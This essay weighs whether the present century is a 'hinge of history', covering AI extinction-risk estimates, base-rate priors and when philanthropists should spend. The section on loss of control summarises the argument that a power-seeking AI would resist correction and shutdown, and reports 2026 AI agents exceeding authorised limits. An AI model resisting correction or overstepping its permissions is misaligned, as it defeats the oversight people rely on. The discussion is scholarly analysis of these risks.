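- Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, thinks the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade is more than 10%. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, calls 10% "not unreasonable" but says nobody knows how to make a sensible estimate. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, quotes both.
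- Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 published AI researchers in late 2023. The median chance of extinction, or of a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, was 5% or 10% depending on how they worded the question.
- Superforecasters in a 2022 tournament gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and a 2.1% chance that it would kill at least a tenth of humanity, according to The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026). The AI specialists in the tournament gave a median of about 3% for extinction.

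People usually judge forecasters by waiting to see whether they were right, but Harford notes that this is not fully satisfactory when the forecast is that everyone will die. He describes a new project in which AI forecasters also predict smaller disasters, such as AI causing a thousand deaths, so that people can check at least some of the predictions. These forecasters give AI less than a 5% chance of killing around a billion people by 2050, and put the chance of a catastrophe on that scale from any cause at 8.5%.

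In *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that policy should not be based on any of these figures because no validated model or method lies behind them. If they announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, they say, readers would ask for evidence before taking it seriously. The philosopher Carissa Véliz suspects that the superforecasters are closest to the truth, but she thinks the estimates differ so widely because everyone is clueless. These critics are right that a number adds nothing to the reasons behind it. But the lack of a good estimate doesn't make the risk low, and a government that ignores the danger is also relying on a guess.

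The argument over these numbers may matter less to the hinge of history hypothesis than it seems. If the risk stays the same in every century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth adds 0.1v whether that risk is 0.38% or 50%. If the risk falls to 0.1% after this century, the same cut adds 0.38v when this century's risk is 0.38% and 50v when it is 50%. So the present level of risk affects how special this century is only if the danger later falls, and none of these forecasters estimated the risk in the centuries after AI arrives.

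### Sudden and gradual loss of control

Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, review what they call the Problem of Power-Seeking. An AI that can plan ahead will do better at almost any ambitious goal if it has more money and computing power, and if nobody switches it off. If its goals differ from its developers', it may therefore resist correction, even if those goals look harmless. The argument assumes, among other things, that developers will build systems with lasting goals, that they will fail to notice when the goals are wrong, and that the systems will be capable enough to seize power. An AI that cared only about finishing its current task would have much less reason to do so.

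In 2026, AI agents at more than one company went beyond what their developers had authorised them to do. This is good evidence that developers can't yet reliably keep AI within its limits, even when it is much weaker than the systems the argument is about. It doesn't show that the agents had lasting goals of their own, or that they could have held on to power once people tried to stop them. People who were calm mainly because they expected AI always to do as it was told should now be more worried, while those who expected failures but thought people would contain them have less reason to change their minds.

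In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe a slower danger that doesn't require any AI to rebel. They argue that institutions serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems can do nearly all the work, institutions will have less reason to serve people. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies could ignore a strike, much as some oil-rich governments can ignore their citizens now.

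Each change could make the next one harder to resist. A company that replaces staff with AI earns more, and can spend some of the money lobbying for laws that let it replace more workers. Its competitors have to copy it or lose business. Citizens might ask their government to intervene, but officials who rely on AI for advice and revenue may not want to. Kulveit and colleagues think people could permanently lose their influence this way, which would be an existential catastrophe even if everyone survived. They also think people might eventually be unable to get what they need to live.

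People would begin with many advantages. They own the companies, they can vote for higher taxes on them, and aligned AI systems could look after their interests. But most people own very little of any AI company, and property and votes protect people only as far as courts and governments enforce them. The process by which people lost control would resemble the spread of farming, in which foragers who kept to their old way of life lost their land to neighbours who farmed. It might also take decades, and no single year would stand out as the turning point. AI could then settle the long-run future without a short decisive period, although the changes would be much easier to reverse early on.

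### Who would shape the future instead

Thorstad's model gives no value to anything that happens after a catastrophe. This assumption fits extinction with no successor better than it fits an AI takeover, since the AI would probably build its own civilisation. On MacAskill's account in the Forethought essay, a takeover would therefore change who shapes the future, and its long-run importance would depend on how much worse the AI's civilisation was than ours. If that civilisation were 90% as good as ours, preventing the takeover would be worth about 2v in the worked example instead of 20v. If it were worse than no civilisation at all, preventing the takeover would be worth more than 20v.

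MacAskill makes a similar point about extinction without AI. If people died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would develop a civilisation while the Earth was still habitable. If none did, he gives roughly even odds that aliens would eventually settle this part of the universe. If both chances are one half, the chance that someone would replace us is three in four, so lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would raise the chance of any civilisation existing here by only a quarter of a point. These are guesses about events hundreds of millions of years away. But someone who accepts them, and who thinks the replacements would be about as good as we are, can believe that human extinction would be terrible for everyone alive today and still deny that it would have much effect on the value of the long-run future.

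## Is it too improbable that we live at the decisive time?

The arguments about growth, lock-in and catastrophe rest on claims about particular technologies, but MacAskill raised an objection that applies to all of them. If civilisation lasts for millions of years, a vast number of people will live, and very few of them can be among the most influential. The chance that we are among those few seems too small for ordinary evidence to overcome. MacAskill no longer finds this persuasive, but anyone who calls AI a hinge of history still has to answer it.

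### The base-rate argument

MacAskill takes the hypothesis to mean that we are among the very most influential people, perhaps the top million, out of an astronomical number who will ever live. He bases the prior for this claim on what Bostrom called the self-sampling assumption, that people should reason as if they were picked at random from everyone who ever lives. If there are n people and m of them have some property, the prior chance of having it is m/n. For example, someone in Scotland who knows nothing else relevant should put their chance of being one of the country's 100 funniest people at 100 in 5.4 million.

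MacAskill's figure of 10,000 trillion people still to come, or 10¹⁶, assumes that they stay on Earth. The Milky Way has about 100 billion stars. If people settled only 0.1% of them, with the same population around each, the total would be:

10¹¹ × 0.001 × 10¹⁶ = 10²⁴, or a trillion trillion people

The prior chance of being among the million most influential people is then 10⁶/10²⁴, or one in a million trillion. That is about as likely as being dealt a royal flush three times in a row. Even with only 100 trillion people to come, the chance is one in 100 million.

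A low prior can still lead to a high probability if the evidence is strong enough. Statisticians measure the strength of evidence with the Bayes factor, which is how many times more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. The rule for using it is:

new odds = old odds × Bayes factor

Raising the probability from one in 100 million to one in ten requires a Bayes factor of about ten million. Under reasonable assumptions, a randomised trial that just reaches the usual standard of statistical significance has a Bayes factor of about three, and statisticians regard 100 as decisive. The arguments for a time of perils or a coming lock-in are informal and mostly concern events that haven't happened. When MacAskill wrote, few outside critics had examined them closely. He saw no reason to give them three million times as much weight as such a trial.

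The comparison with trials is a little misleading, because everyday evidence is often far stronger than the evidence from a trial. A lottery winner who checks her ticket against the published numbers overcomes odds of millions to one in a few seconds. MacAskill accepts this, so he needs to explain why the hinge of history hypothesis is harder to believe than a lottery win.

### Why an ordered pack is suspicious

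His reason is that the hypothesis is "fishy" as well as improbable. Suppose someone shuffles a pack of cards and deals them face up. The chance of getting that exact sequence was about one in 10⁶⁸, yet nobody watching would doubt that the pack had been shuffled, because no other explanation would have made that sequence likely. Now suppose the cards come out in perfect order, from the two to the ace of clubs and then through each of the other suits. A fair shuffle is just as unlikely to produce this sequence, but it would be quite likely if nobody had shuffled the pack. Even if the chance of an unshuffled pack was only one in a million before the deal, it is now about 10⁶² times as likely as a fair shuffle.

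MacAskill argues that anyone who concludes that they live at the most important time in history should suspect a mistake, because people who reason badly may often reach this conclusion, whereas people who reason well almost never would. He gives two reasons why mistakes are likely. People notice what is happening around them more easily than they can imagine the technologies and institutions of the distant future. And people like him, who want governments to do more to prevent extinction, would be pleased if everyone thought the risk was high, which may bias their judgement. In an earlier post, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, he also says that people have often exaggerated the dangers of new technology, including trains and bicycles.

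People have claimed before that they lived at a decisive time. In the third century BCE, the statesman Li Si urged the king of Qin to conquer the other Chinese states at once, before they could unite against him, calling it "the one moment in 10,000 ages". John Adams, later the second US president, wrote that the institutions Americans were creating would "not wholly wear out for thousands of years", and that if the institutions began badly, they could return to the right path only by accident.

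The 2019 post uses such cases to estimate how strong the evidence is. Suppose people at the true hinge would certainly see signs of it, and that people in one of the last hundred centuries mistakenly saw equally convincing signs. The Bayes factor is then 100, which would raise a prior of one in 100,000 to about one in 1,000. MacAskill thinks one century in a hundred is a cautious estimate, since people might have seen such signs during the lives of Buddha, Jesus and Muhammad, the Reformation, the start of industrialisation and the two world wars.

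These examples are weaker objections than they look. Li Si's advice worked, and Qin had conquered its rivals by 221 BCE. The dynasty collapsed about fifteen years later, but the ideal of a single Chinese empire lasted for two thousand years. Adams may turn out to be right about American institutions, especially if MacAskill is right that AI could preserve them. It is too early to call either man simply mistaken. They also had different evidence from people today, since neither knew of a technology that might kill everyone or keep a government in power forever. The examples do show that intelligent people readily believe their own time is unique, which is a good reason to require more evidence than a feeling that events are moving fast.

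### What if there is no long future?

MacAskill's figures assume that a vast number of people are still to come. Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, objects that this departs from Parfit's idea, which was that the present is a hinge because humanity might not survive it. On MacAskill's definition, the hypothesis includes the claim that humanity lasts for a very long time, so anyone who knew the hypothesis was true would see no urgency in preventing extinction this century.

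Mogensen suggests an easy repair, which is to say only that the expected number of future people is astronomical. Someone who thinks extinction may be near can accept that. But then the prior is no longer tiny. Let N be the number of people alive now or in the future, in millions. If N is known to be n, the chance of being in the top million is 1/n. If N is uncertain, the chance is the average of 1/n over all the possibilities:

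Σ (1/n) × Pr(N = n) = E(1/N)

The probability that we are in the top million is E(1/N), the average of one over the population, which can be very different from 1/E(N), one over the average population. Suppose N is equally likely to be 1 or 1,000,000. Half the time N is 1 and we are certain to be in the top million, so E(1/N) is slightly over one half. The average of N is about 500,000, so 1/E(N) is about one in 500,000.

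Suppose there is a 10% chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion people is the last. In that case N is 7,700, so this possibility contributes 0.1 × 1/7,700, or about one in 77,000, to the prior. The other possibilities can only add to this, so the prior is at least thirteen trillion times MacAskill's one in a million trillion.

Counting past people doesn't restore the tiny prior. At least 100 billion people have lived, which would put the chance of being among the million most influential of them at no more than one in 100,000. But Mogensen replies that a comparison with the dead is irrelevant to someone deciding whether to spend money now or save it. MacAskill also believes that people now are more influential than any earlier generation, and his separate argument that influence will keep rising depends on this.

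Even one in 77,000 understates how likely the hypothesis is on Mogensen's assumptions. If this were certainly the last generation, a randomly chosen person would still have only a one in 7,700 chance of being in the top million, because most people have little influence at any time, including a decisive one. But if there is a 10% chance that nobody comes after us, the probability that the million most influential people from now on are already alive is at least 10%.

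But that 10% consists entirely of futures in which humanity dies out. If a trillion trillion people follow us, the prior chance of being among the most influential is as small as MacAskill says. Mogensen's reply therefore supports the Time of Perils view more than the Value Lock-In view, since enormous numbers of people could live under the locked-in values.

Ord made a related objection in the comments on the 2019 post. If humanity faces a serious risk of extinction this century and people can reduce it, this century has a good chance of being the most influential. Anyone who gives that almost no chance before looking at the evidence must also think such a risk is almost impossible. It seems wrong that someone could learn so much about pathogens or AI from the size of the galaxy. Ord compares this reasoning to that of Bostrom's presumptuous philosopher, who tells physicists not to bother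 with an experiment because he has already worked out the result by counting observers.

### A prior that favours early times

Ord also proposed that when nobody knows how long a series will last, the prior should fall over time instead of being equal up to some arbitrary end point. A falling prior has further support in the case of extinction and lock-in, because either would prevent a later event of the same kind. If the chance of lock-in is the same in every century that begins without it, lock-in is most likely to come in the first century, because it may already have happened before a later century begins.

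To put numbers on this, he uses Laplace's law of succession. If something has not happened in n periods, and nothing else is known about how likely it is, the chance that it happens in the next period is:

1/(n + 2)

Ord thinks it makes more sense to estimate the chance of a decisive event this century by counting lives than by counting years, since more people have more opportunities to change history. He estimates that about a twentieth of everyone who has ever lived is alive now, which gives a chance of about 5%. Counting the roughly 2,000 centuries of human existence instead gives about one in 2,000. A variant of the lives method that Ord prefers gives 2.5%, and moderately strong evidence could then raise the probability well above 10%.

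MacAskill had several objections:

- The method gives absurd answers for other superlatives. The first person ever to live would have to think there was a 50% chance of being the strongest person ever, even if billions of people were going to follow.
- The answer depends on the starting point. Counting from the first mammals gives a very different result from counting from the first computers.
- The probabilities don't add up to one. If there are going to be exactly three people, their chances of being the most influential add up to three quarters, although one of them must be.
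- It would have led people to expect the decisive event long ago. Applied to centuries, it gives only a one in 2,001 chance of getting this far without one.

Ord replied that he would use the method for events that rule out later ones, or when nobody knows how many people there will be, but not for strength or beauty when the population size is known. He accepted that the long wait counted against his prior, but didn't think it was conclusive. His main point was that the prior should fall over time, and he offered Laplace's law mostly as an illustration. MacAskill agreed that earlier generations should get more weight, but thought Ord's prior favoured them too strongly. In the later chapter, MacAskill calls the proposal a red herring and treats the reasons for favouring early people as evidence to consider after choosing a prior.

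Another commenter on the post suggested averaging over several simple patterns, in which influence stays level, rises, falls, or has a single peak. The commenter first guessed that there was a 20% chance that the most influential moment was in the past and a 1% chance that it would come in the next thousand years. After allowing for people's ability to affect the future but not the past, the commenter raised these guesses to more than 50% for the past and 2% for the next thousand years.

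How much evidence the hypothesis needs depends heavily on the choice of prior. The table shows the Bayes factor needed to raise each prior to a probability of one in ten. The priors don't all concern quite the same claim, since Ord's is about a period and the first three are about individuals, but the comparison is still useful.

| Prior | Where it comes from | Bayes factor needed |
|---|---|---|
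| 1 in a million trillion | MacAskill, with a trillion trillion people to come | about 10¹⁷ |
| 1 in 100 million | MacAskill, with 100 trillion people to come | about 11 million |
| 1 in 77,000 | Mogensen, with a 10% chance that this generation is the last | about 8,600 |
| 1 in 2,000 | 1% confidence in Ord's prior and 99% in MacAskill's | about 220 |
| 1 in 20 | Ord, counting lives | about 2 |

Someone who is 99% sure that MacAskill's prior is right therefore needs far less evidence than someone who is completely sure. Nobody has a good enough theory of how to choose priors to be completely sure of one. In *Some initial thoughts on “Are We Living At The Hinge Of History”?*, Ben Snodin finds the self-sampling assumption useful, but he also leans towards being uncertain about the prior, and so towards not ruling out a time of perils or an AI lock-in too firmly. He points out that people who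 believe in lock-in could make their view less improbable by supposing that the lock-in would eventually end.

### The coincidence of being early

In *Thoughts on whether we're living at the most influential time in history*, AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris agrees with MacAskill that there is a real coincidence to explain, but argues that it is how early we live. If there will be a trillion trillion people, the chance that a random one of them is among the first 100 billion is one in ten trillion. About a tenth of those 100 billion are alive today, so even if this is the most influential century of all, living in it is only about ten times as surprising as living this early.

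Someone who already accepts that we are early shouldn't find it very surprising that our time is also influential. A small population on one planet is easier to wipe out than a civilisation spread across many stars. People may also invent technologies that could destroy them before they invent ones that make them permanently safe. Shlegeris thinks both ideas would seem reasonable to someone who didn't know which period they lived in.

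This leaves the puzzle of why we would be so early. Shlegeris says that people who insist we can't be exceptional should conclude that we are not really early. That could be because the future is short. Philosophers defend this idea with the doomsday argument, which holds that people should expect to find themselves somewhere in the middle of human history, not at the very beginning. MacAskill rejects that conclusion because he accepts the self-indication assumption, which gives more prior weight to possible worlds with more people and so cancels the doomsday argument. But the assumption doesn't determine which of those people will be influential, so he thinks his own argument still holds.

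Another possibility is that we live in a computer simulation. People in the far future might simulate the most important period in their history more often than any other, in order to study it. Anyone who seems to live in that period would then be more likely than most to be simulated, and a simulated person could do little to affect the real long-run future. MacAskill includes this argument in the 2019 post but prefers the more mundane explanation that the case for a hinge is weaker than it seems. Carl Shulman replied in the comments that even if simulated people greatly outnumbered the originals, the originals might affect so many real lives that their choices would still account for most of the good at stake. Someone who doesn't know which they are should then act as if they are real.

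Karnofsky, in *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild*, argues that nobody can avoid an extraordinary conclusion. For years he doubted his own arguments, probably mainly because living at such a special time seemed strange. Then he considered the alternatives, such as the view that people will settle the galaxy, but not for another 100,000 years. On a chart of the galaxy's whole history, that date and this century are less than one pixel apart, so we would still live at almost the exact moment when an empty galaxy begins to fill.

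A more thorough sceptic might say that people will never settle the galaxy, because they will destroy themselves, lose interest, or find it impossible. Karnofsky thinks the chance of some such outcome is more than 50%, but that being nearly certain of it would take remarkable confidence about technology and human choices. Settling space looks feasible, yet the galaxy looks empty. It would be less strange if the galaxy were full of other civilisations or if space travel seemed hopeless. He thinks the best explanation is that intelligent life is extremely rare. If astronomers found signs of it elsewhere, he would become much more sceptical, since whatever had stopped those civilisations from spreading would probably stop us too.

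Karnofsky is persuasive about the period as a whole. Anyone who expects a galaxy-wide civilisation has to accept that people alive today are among its first members, and ordinary evidence supports this, such as the fact that nobody has settled beyond Earth yet. That makes it hard to reject the hinge of history hypothesis just because it would make us unusual. But 100,000 years contain 1,000 centuries. If the hinge falls in one of them, the chance that it is ours is only one in 1,000, unless we have some further reason to single out this century.

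### One planet and growth that cannot last

MacAskill considers two facts about the present that might provide such a reason. The first is that everyone lives on one planet, so a single disaster could reach them all. The population and economy are also tiny compared with those of an interstellar civilisation, so a given amount of money is an unusually large share of total wealth. And a person can now communicate with almost anyone else in less than a second, whereas a message would take four years to reach the nearest star and 100,000 years to cross the galaxy.

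He thinks this should greatly raise the probability of the hypothesis, mainly because civilisation is so small. He gives less weight to the danger of living on one planet. The chance of a large asteroid striking in any year is about one in 100 million, astronomers have found all the near-Earth asteroids more than ten kilometres across, and many mammals survived the impact that killed the dinosaurs. Easy communication could also last a long time, since people may remain on Earth for tens of thousands of years and could still exchange messages within hours after spreading through the solar system.

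The second fact is the speed of economic growth, which MacAskill considers the strongest evidence for the hypothesis. The world economy grows by about 3.5% a year. Suppose it slowed to 2% and stayed there for 10,000 years. Output would be larger by a factor of:

1.02^10,000 ≈ 10⁸⁶

If growth continued at today's rate for 10,000 years, there would be about 10¹⁹ times today's world output for every atom in the galaxy, which contains something like 10⁶⁷ atoms. That isn't physically plausible, even if much of the output takes the form of ideas or entertainment. Growth must therefore become far slower within 10,000 years, a very short part of a civilisation that lasts for millions. When technology advances quickly, people are also more likely to reach any particular invention that could decide the future, such as a weapon or a form of AI.

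MacAskill uses this to reach a probability much higher than his prior. If there is a 10% chance that the most influential time falls in the period of fast growth, there is at least a 10% chance that it falls within these 10,000 years. He doesn't need to judge whether any particular prediction about AI is right.

The argument supports a range of millennia, though, not this century in particular. If the 10% is spread evenly over a hundred centuries, each gets 0.1%. That is the low end of MacAskill's 2019 estimate. After considering the evidence, he put the probability that this is the most influential century at between 0.1% and 1%, while warning that the figures felt "very made-up and very unstable". The chapter doesn't give a figure. It concludes that the most influential people may well live in the next few thousand years, but probably not now. Someone deciding when to spend money can compare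 even fewer centuries, since few people could pass money on for more than about a thousand years. Over that period, the odds against the present being the most influential time are far less extreme.

But the 10% doesn't have to be spread evenly. If AI raised growth to 30% a year, output would grow by a factor of 10⁸⁶ in about 750 years instead of 10,000 years, and this century would be a much larger part of the period of fast growth. So whether the hinge is likely to be this century depends partly on whether AI will speed up growth, a question the base-rate argument was supposed to avoid.

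### Why MacAskill changed his mind

MacAskill's view was shifting even before his recent work on AI. *What We Owe the Future* came out in the same year as the printed chapter, and in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson reads the book as claiming that no period of human history matters more than roughly the next hundred years. The two works may not contradict each other, because a century can be pivotal without being the best time to spend money. But in the book MacAskill is more open to the idea that people living now have unusual power over the future.

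By 2025 the change was explicit. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill attributes it partly to how well detailed reasoning has predicted events compared with base rates. In January 2020, for example, base rates suggested that a new disease was unlikely to disrupt the whole world, but someone reasoning in detail could see that coronavirus cases were growing exponentially and that daily life would soon have to change if the growth continued. From an informal comparison, he thinks that people he knows who reason in detail have consistently made better predictions about the pandemic, the arrival of vaccines, the price of solar power, and progress in AI. Some of them also made a lot of money by betting on their predictions.

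His other reason is the evidence on AI itself. When he first made his argument, there was little evidence beyond informal reasoning. By 2025, AI systems were doing fairly well on tests of machine-learning research, and there were good records of how fast computing power and algorithms were improving. He also argues that the next five to ten years are special because AI companies are going from a tiny share of the world economy to a large one, which can happen only once. For example, if spending on AI began at 1% of world output and tripled every year, it would exceed world output in a little over four years. Investment can't grow that fast for long, so if more investment can produce AGI, it is especially likely to do so while the growth lasts.

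This last argument resembles the one about economic growth, but it picks out a decade instead of 10,000 years, so it directly addresses the limit MacAskill found in his chapter. However, it only gives a reason to expect AGI soon and doesn't show how long the effects of AGI would last. His answer to that question is the estimate in the Forethought essay that this century will settle about a third of the uncertainty about the future's value. If that uncertainty were spread evenly over the next million years, each century would account for 0.01%.

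The record of successful predictions is weaker support than the evidence on AI. MacAskill says he wishes he had kept a formal score. Without one, we can easily remember the people who were right about the pandemic and forget those who were just as confident about something that never happened. The successful predictions were also about events only months or years away, so they are better evidence that detailed reasoning can predict a technology than that it can predict the technology's effects on the distant future.

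MacAskill acknowledges that some superforecasters disagree with him, and they tend to rely on broad trends. Their disagreement should carry some weight because, unlike the people he admires, they earned their reputation by making forecasts that were scored. But both groups earned their reputations on questions that resolved fairly soon, and neither has been tested on which century will matter most.

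## Will later generations have more influence than we do?

A donor only has to decide whether to spend money now or invest it for someone else to spend later, which doesn't require knowing which century will matter most in all of history. MacAskill argues in his chapter that people who care about the long-run future should generally invest. If civilisation may last for billions of years, waiting two centuries uses up almost none of that future, and the money grows in the meantime. For him, investment also includes time spent recruiting others who share one's aims.

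### What saving could earn

At a real return of 5% a year, money grows over 200 years by a factor of:

1.05^200 ≈ 17,000

Much of this growth only matches the growth of the world economy. If the return is one percentage point higher than the economy's growth rate, the money's share of the economy rises about sevenfold over 200 years, since 1.01^200 is about 7.3. Which figure matters depends on what the donor wants to buy. A mosquito net may cost no more in a richer world, so the larger figure is a fair guide to how many nets she could buy. The sevenfold figure is a better guide if she wants to hire researchers, whose wages rise with the economy, or to outspend a rival lobby, which requires a larger share of the total.

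If twice as much money always does twice as much good, spending now is better than waiting 200 years only when each dollar does 17,000 times as much good now as it would then, or about seven times as much if only the share matters. Diminishing returns lower these thresholds, to about 130 and 2.7 if η is 0.5 in Trammell's formula for expected good.

Savings can also fail to achieve what the donor intended. A government may seize them, or the heirs may not share the donor's goals. Extinction or an early lock-in would leave nothing useful to spend them on. The table combines these risks into one annual chance of loss.

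| Annual chance of loss | Chance the savings last 200 years | How many times as influential the present must be, if the amount matters | The same, if the share matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 17,000 | 7.3 |
| 0.5% | 37% | 6,300 | 2.7 |
| 1% | 13% | 2,300 | 1.0 |
| 2% | 1.8% | 300 | 0.13 |

MacAskill treats the annual risk of extinction or lock-in as a separate reason to discount later spending, so someone can agree with him that later people will be more influential and still decide to spend now. A 1% annual risk cancels a one-percentage-point advantage in returns. At 2%, a donor who cares about her share should spend now even if people in 200 years will be seven times as influential.

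When Benjamin Franklin died in 1790, he left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia in a plan to save for 200 years. The money was mainly to be lent to young craftsmen at 5%. By 1990 Boston's fund held about $5 million and Philadelphia's about $2 million, less than he had calculated. The money lasted, but once factories had replaced most apprenticeships, the cities had trouble finding young craftsmen who wanted the loans.

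### The European of 1600

MacAskill argues by induction that later people will do more good with each dollar, whether or not they have more dollars. He claims that people have become more influential in this sense over time, mainly because knowledge and opportunities have grown. Both should keep growing, so the people we could pass resources to will probably be more influential than we are.

MacAskill's main example is a well-educated European in 1600, who believed that witches could summon storms, that mice arose spontaneously from piles of straw, and that a corpse would bleed if the murderer came near. The existential risks of the time came from things like asteroids and supervolcanoes, which nobody had identified as dangers or could have prevented. MacAskill gives most weight to morality. Educated Europeans generally thought that slavery was natural, that torture was acceptable, and that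 women and people of other races and religions mattered less than Christian men. Someone with those beliefs who set out to improve the distant future might well have paid for the persecution of heretics, so it would have been better for them to leave the money to us.

The comparison with 1920 or 1970 is closer, because by then people could have known that new technology might threaten humanity's survival. But scientists developed the idea of nuclear winter only in the 1980s, and philosophers did little serious work on population ethics before Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* in 1984. MacAskill thinks the trend holds even for people who only want to help their contemporaries. Donors in the 1920s couldn't buy cheap lifesaving medicines for the world's poorest people because the medicines didn't exist. Donors in the 1970s could, and eradicating smallpox was very cost-effective, but the long record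 of failed aid projects suggests that they could not reliably have identified it in advance.

Later people may do more good with the same money because they know more. Suppose you have a 60% chance of choosing the right project, which would do one unit of good, and a later person will have an 80% chance. Passing on the money would do 0.2 units more good on average, so it is worthwhile if less than that is lost in the process. MacAskill expects large gains of this kind because so much is still unknown, including how big a disaster civilisation could recover from and how to act when unsure which moral view is right.

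MacAskill argues that, even on this reasoning, some generation should spend its resources rather than keep saving them. Learning will eventually slow down, and each generation of delay leaves a little less future to influence, so at some point the losses from waiting will exceed the gains.

However, the past rise in influence is weaker evidence than it looks, because both MacAskill and his opponents would expect it. If the hinge of history is now, influence should have risen from 1600 until today and should fall only afterwards. Knowledge can also grow while opportunities disappear. A donor today knows far more about smallpox than anyone did in 1967, when the World Health Organization began its intensified campaign to eradicate it, but can do nothing more with that knowledge because the disease is gone. On the Value Lock-In view, most opportunities to shape the future would disappear in the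 same way, however wise later generations were. *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy* notes that there is no simple model or data to show how the cost of reducing existential risk changes over time.

MacAskill gives one argument that rapid change makes the present less influential. Most people care mainly about their own lifetimes, so we would expect them to neglect projects whose benefits arrive centuries later. In a stable world, longtermists could take on these projects with relatively few resources. When technology changes quickly, they can't predict the conditions their projects will face, so they lose much of that advantage.

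### Mogensen's reply

Mogensen doubts that MacAskill has defined influentialness clearly enough for the argument to work. Influence depends on how much good someone can expect to do, so it matters whose expectations we use. MacAskill says we should use our own. But judged by our beliefs, a European in 1600 could have done a great deal of good, such as by persuading midwives to wash their hands. That person's ignorance lowers the expected good only if we use the beliefs of the time.

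The appeal to morality has a similar problem. MacAskill measures how much good people could do, whether or not they do it. Someone who approves of slavery could still pay to free slaves. Mistaken moral views therefore make people less likely to do good without reducing how much good they could do.

Mogensen proposes a fix for both problems. We imagine that people in 1600 had tried to do as much good as possible through direct spending, guided by their own moral and factual beliefs. We then use our own beliefs to judge how much good they would have done. On this measure, ignorance and prejudice do reduce influence, as MacAskill wants.

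Mogensen finds it harder to repair the distinction between spending and investing. MacAskill classes time spent recruiting altruists as investment, but he suggests that shaping people's values through a religion might have been a good opportunity for direct spending in 1600. It isn't clear why one should count as investment and the other as spending, or how to class money spent on recruitment. If investing means using resources for a distant benefit, which is the natural definition, then everything a longtermist does to improve the far future is investment, and longtermists have no choice to make between spending and investing.

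He also points out that a donor has to compare spending now with investing now, but MacAskill's trend covers only spending. If investing had always done as much expected good as spending, and both had risen together, the evidence would suggest that the two are equally good today, and the rising trend would give no reason to save.

This last objection needs a strong assumption, that savings were usually lost or misused before later generations could spend them. If people in 1600 could have passed money safely to people who would do more good with it, saving it would have done more good than spending it. The assumption may well be true, since wars, inflation and dishonest trustees have ruined many old endowments, but it concerns the risk of loss, which a donor has to estimate anyway.

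The inductive argument therefore still holds in a modest form. A donor can set aside the general distinction and compare two particular plans, such as building a vaccine factory this year and leaving the same sum to a foundation that studies pandemics. The foundation will probably know more in thirty years, which is a reason to wait. But that doesn't show that the foundation will still be able to prevent a pandemic, or that it will still want to.

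### The next thousand years

Greg Lewis, commenting on MacAskill's earlier post, pointed out that donors need only compare the present with times their money could reach. MacAskill accepts this and considers the narrower claim that we are among the most influential people who will live in the next 1,000 years.

If each of the next ten centuries were equally likely to be the most influential, ours would start with a one in ten chance, and evidence with a Bayes factor of nine would raise that to one in two. MacAskill still thinks it improbable that ours is the most influential. Life on one planet and fast economic growth don't set this century apart, since both may continue well beyond 2200.

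The best time to spend is not always the most influential time, because it also depends on how much a fund would grow and whether it would survive. Suppose the next century will be three times as influential as this one, and a fund that survives until then will have 2.7 times its current share of the world economy. If the fund has only a 10% chance of surviving, saving does 3 × 2.7 × 0.1, or about 0.8 times as much expected good as spending now. If instead this century is twice as influential as the next and the fund is certain to survive, saving does 2.7 / 2, or about 1.35 times as much.

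MacAskill doesn't entirely rule out saving for more than 1,000 years. A fund that lasted that long might own a significant fraction of the world's wealth, so even a small chance of success could be worth a lot. But a government would have strong reasons to tax or seize such a fund long before then.

### How a patient donor should spend

Few donors have to choose between spending everything and spending nothing. Trammell (2024), in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, works out how fast a donor should spend. For someone who is the only source of money for a project, the best share of the budget to spend each year is:

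r + (δ − r)/η

Here r is the rate of return, η sets how quickly returns to spending diminish, and δ is the rate at which the donor discounts the future. A donor who cares equally about all generations can still have a positive δ, because each year brings some risk that the money will become useless.

If the return is 5%, δ is 0.5%, and η is 1, the donor should spend only 0.5% of the fund each year. If returns diminish faster, with η at 2, she should spend 2.75%, because each year's first few dollars do so much good. If they diminish slowly, with η at 0.5, the formula gives a negative number and there is no best plan, since she can always do better by waiting longer. But if she thinks there is a 20% chance each year that AI will make her money useless, she should spend about 20% a year with η at 1, so her view of AI affects how much she should spend far more than her view of the year 2200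 does.

Trammell mainly studies what happens when donors who differ in patience support the same cause. In a survey he cites, 44% of 377 donors in the effective altruism community said they didn't discount future benefits merely for being in the future, while 10% discounted them by at least 5% a year. In the simplest version of his model, the impatient donor funds the cause alone until their money runs out, and then the patient donor starts spending. The impatient donor can take advantage of this by spending even faster, knowing that the patient one will pay later.

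A patient donor waits because money does the most good when the least is being spent on a cause. Suppose η is 1, and other donors will spend $1 billion on a cause this year but only $1 million in some later year. An extra dollar would do about 1,000 times as much good in the later year, even before it earns any interest. Laws that force charitable funds to pay out a minimum each year limit this waiting. Trammell shows that when a patient donor has only a tiny share of a cause's money, such a law can cost the donor almost as much as confiscation would. In 2021 two American senators proposed payout requirements for donor-advised funds, which are accounts that hold money already committed to charity.

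The model assumes that a dollar's worth of work does as much good in one year as in another, apart from discounting, so it leaves out the main question about a hinge of history. The case for patience is also weaker when the donor aims to help poor people. Bouchard (2025), in *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, points out that a donor with $10 billion could give it to poor people today and they could invest it themselves at the same return, a choice nobody can give to people in the year 3000.

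### Saving for an intelligence explosion

An intelligence explosion would shorten the wait between saving money and using it from centuries to years. MacAskill now thinks the present probably is special, but he still favours saving, at least for large donors. In *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, a Forethought podcast episode released on 30 July 2026, he and his colleague Tom Davidson argue that philanthropists should spend most of their money during an intelligence explosion rather than before it.

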